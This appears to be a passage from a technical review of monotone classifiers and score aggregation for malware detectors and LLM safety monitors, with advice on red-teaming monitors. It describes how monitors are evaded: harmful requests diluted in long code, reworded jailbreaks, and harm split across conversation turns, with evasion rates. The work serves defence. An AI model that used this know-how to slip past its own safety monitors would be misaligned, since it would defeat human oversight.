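The constraint made the two malware detectors miss more malware but barely changed their FPR, which was roughly 8% to 9% with or without it, judging by their published precision. The spam filters missed more spam and also raised more false alarms. If the test emails had the same mix as the full collections, the FPR rose from about 5% to 15% on the 2006 emails and from about 0.2% to 7% on the 2007 ones, possibly because the filters without the constraint relied heavily on words typical of legitimate mail.

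An operator can avoid much of this loss in detection by running both kinds of classifier and flagging whatever either one flags. Incer and colleagues' combination caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotone half caught 56%, and adding features to the malware cannot reduce that share. A monotone classifier catches 62% by itself, but in the combination the two halves' false positives together have to stay within the limit. Microsoft later described using monotonic models in its own malware defences and credited Incer and colleagues with the idea.

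The 0.6% of files that still got past MalConv show how the guarantee can fail in practice. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special symbol, and the network had learned to treat this padding as slightly suspicious. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding, which removed a feature that raised the score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) identifies a deeper problem, which is that MalConv first converts each byte into a list of learned numbers, and non-negative weights do not make that step monotone. Other researchers have evaded the constrained version. The constraint has to hold all the way from the raw input to the score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that histograms, another common feature, also break it, because adding one item lowers the share of all the others.

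A recent malware detector, described in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), avoids the problem by processing each feature of an Android app separately. It turns each feature into a list of numbers, combines the lists by taking either the sum or the maximum in each position, and passes the result to a final classifier. The table gives F1 without an attack and the share of initially detected malware that evades the detector after an attacker with full knowledge of it adds harmless features.

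| Combination and final classifier | F1 | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, unconstrained | 37.8 | 100% |
| Maximum, unconstrained | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Sum, monotone | 36.3 | 0% |
| Maximum, monotone | 38.4 | 0% |

The attacker can't lower the maximum by adding features, but an unconstrained final classifier can still treat a higher maximum as a sign of harmlessness. Only the monotone classifier stopped the attack, and it reduced F1 by about a fifth.

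Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature of some piece of malware, a monotone classifier must score the app at least as high. With a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 32% of the malware had such a harmless counterpart, but only 3% did when the detector could read every feature in the app. Describing the input in more detail therefore reduces the loss caused by the constraint.

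### Monotone rules for language models

The closest equivalent for language models is erase-and-check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It runs an ordinary safety filter h, which returns 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, on the prompt P and on shortened versions of it:

g(P) = max over i from 0 to d of h(P without its last i tokens)

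If the filter flags a harmful prompt, g also flags that prompt with up to d tokens added at the end, because one of the shortened versions that g checks is the original prompt. The share of harmful prompts certified this way is therefore the share that the filter catches without an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, that share was 92%, and 97% of safe prompts passed. With a small trained classifier as the filter, the figures were 100% and 98%.

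These guarantees cover additions but not rewording. They also take a lot of compute if the extra text can be anywhere in the prompt. The filter has to run about 2,000 times to check a 100-token prompt for one inserted block of up to 20 tokens. An FPR of 2% to 3% is high for a monitor, and Kumar and colleagues measured it on safe prompts they had generated themselves, not on a benchmark of hard benign inputs. Such inputs could be a particular problem. "How to make a bomb disposal robot" is harmless, but removing the last two words leaves a harmful request, so the rule has to flag both.

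Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, applied the constraint inside a language model by making some layers of T5-small, a small model that summarises news articles, monotone in a set of chosen directions. The share of successful attacks, meaning those that degraded the result by more than 10%, fell from 63% to 19%, and summary quality fell by about 3%. But the attention layers remained unconstrained, so the model as a whole is not guaranteed to be monotone. The attack also relies on gradients, which the researchers think the constraint weakens, so an attack that doesn't use gradients might succeed more often. Nobody has shown that the method helps a safety monitor.

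An AI judge can be given a similar rule as a written instruction. Under the scoring instructions in *TRACE* (2026), the judge must not lower a harm score merely because the user gives the request an academic, fictional or journalistic framing, or raise it merely because the topic is sensitive. The judge can still consider context, but there is no guarantee that it will follow these instructions.

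The nearest precedent for conversations is *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, in which new lines in a running program's log can only raise the probability of malware. A conversation monitor built this way could never withdraw an alarm. Asking users about their intentions, as Guo and colleagues' monitor can, would also make little sense, because the answer could only count against them.

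### The mean and the maximum of many scores

Any monitor that scores a long text in segments has to combine the scores, for example by taking their mean or maximum. If nine segments score 0 and one scores 0.9, the mean is 0.09 and the maximum is 0.9. Someone can lower the mean further by adding harmless segments, but this doesn't change the maximum.

But as with ResponseGuard's sentence-by-sentence checks, each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm on a harmless text. To keep the FPR at 1% for a whole text with 1,000 independent segments, the false-alarm rate per segment can be only about 0.001%.

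Added text can lower the maximum score if it changes the scores of existing segments. In most chatbots, a token's activations depend on the text before it but not on the text after it. If a probe takes the maximum over tokens, text added at the end therefore can't lower its score, but text inserted earlier can change the scores of the tokens that follow.

Kramár and colleagues measured the difference on prompts, most of which were hundreds of thousands of tokens long. They hid short harmful requests in large amounts of computer code, and built harmless prompts the same way with ordinary coding questions. Except where noted, the probes had been trained only on short prompts.

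| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted mean of any 10 neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean failed because the surrounding code diluted the short requests. The highest mean over any short window avoids most of this dilution and is less sensitive than the maximum to one stray token. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

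The researchers chose each threshold on short validation prompts, so these figures do not compare performance at equal false positive rates. Some of the differences come from thresholds that did not suit long prompts. Another version of the maximum, with 20 sets of weights, flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, did compare rules at a fixed FPR. They argue that probes trained with a maximum, or something close to it, fire on isolated technical terms even after seeing plenty of harmless science. Their alternative averages token scores within windows of 16 tokens and trains on the mean of the K highest windows:

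z = (1/K) Σ z̄_t, summed over the K highest windows

With K = 2 in the ten-segment example, the score is 0.45, between the mean and the maximum. He et al. used K = 8 and added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless texts. On biology conversations, this raised the TPR at 1% FPR by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. The gains in chemistry were smaller. On Llama 3.1, the area under the curve on a logarithmic FPR scale rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs.

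The explanation He and colleagues give is that several windows must agree before the probe reports harm. But neighbouring windows overlap in their formula, so a single high-scoring token raises the scores of 16 windows. Eight high windows may therefore reflect only one token. They did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

Even if every segment is scored correctly, the maximum score misses harm that no single segment contains. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every turn stays below the threshold but the turns together become unsafe. Ten turns that each score 0.3 have a mean and a maximum of 0.3. Their sum is 3, and a sum of nonnegative scores, like the maximum, never falls as turns are added, but a long harmless conversation would eventually exceed any fixed limit. *Stateful Guardrails* instead scores the whole conversation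 as it develops.

### Designing the test

Testers should hold out whole families of attack from both training and the choice of threshold, because a random split puts variants of the same attack in both the training and the test data. Kramár and colleagues held out published jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded. Their chosen probe missed 2.4% of the published jailbreaks but 42.5% of the reworded attacks, so testing only on published jailbreaks would have made it look much more reliable than it was. They also checked that the reworded prompts still led to harmful answers, because a rewrite that had become harmless would otherwise count as a successful evasion.

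Held-out attacks are still fixed in advance, while real attackers react to what gets blocked. Testers therefore need access to the deployed monitor and time to adapt to it, and the report should state how many attempts they made and what they could see. Herzog and colleagues show how much an attacker's knowledge matters. Against detectors without a monotone constraint, random additions succeeded 62% of the time on average, and an attacker with full knowledge succeeded 96% of the time. The team should define what counts as a successful bypass before testing starts, as in the red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++.

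The team should also set each rule's threshold to give the same false positive rate (FPR) on the same harmless inputs before comparing the rules, and keep the thresholds fixed while the testers work. If the team retrains the monitor on the attacks the testers find, it has to measure the FPR again.

Some of the harmless inputs should share the format of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues wrote harmless conversations about computer security that develop in the same way as multi-turn attacks. One probe missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks, while the probe they chose missed 26%. The first probe would look far better if it were tested only on attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations, while the chosen probe flagged 11%.

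Long inputs need their own controls because length and dilution usually increase together. *LongGuard* (2026) separates them with two tests. One hides a short labelled sample in neutral text, and the other repeats a harmful sample until it fills the same length. A monitor that fails only the first test has a problem with dilution, while failing the second suggests that length itself is the problem. The team can also vary the harmful text's position and its share of the input. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varies that share from 5% to 50%.

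No published study seems to compare absolute and contrastive scores for language-model monitors while testers adapt to each. The nearest evidence is again from Herzog and colleagues' malware detectors, which they retrained every month on data that included the attacker's modified apps. Retraining reduced evasion of the unconstrained detector from 96.5% to 24.5%. Its F1 was 36.7, or 30.3 when the attacker also avoided the uncertain cases that analysts would review. The monotone detector's F1 was 38.4 in both tests. It therefore scored 2 to 8 points higher than the unconstrained detector under attack, but about 10 points lower without an attack.

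A similar experiment on a language-model monitor would keep the embedding and examples fixed and vary only the score, using four versions: harmful-only, benign-only, contrastive, and contrastive with a monotone constraint. Testers would need to make the same number of attempts against each version. They would also need to develop attacks for each one separately, because replaying attacks found against one score would make the others look harder to evade than they are.
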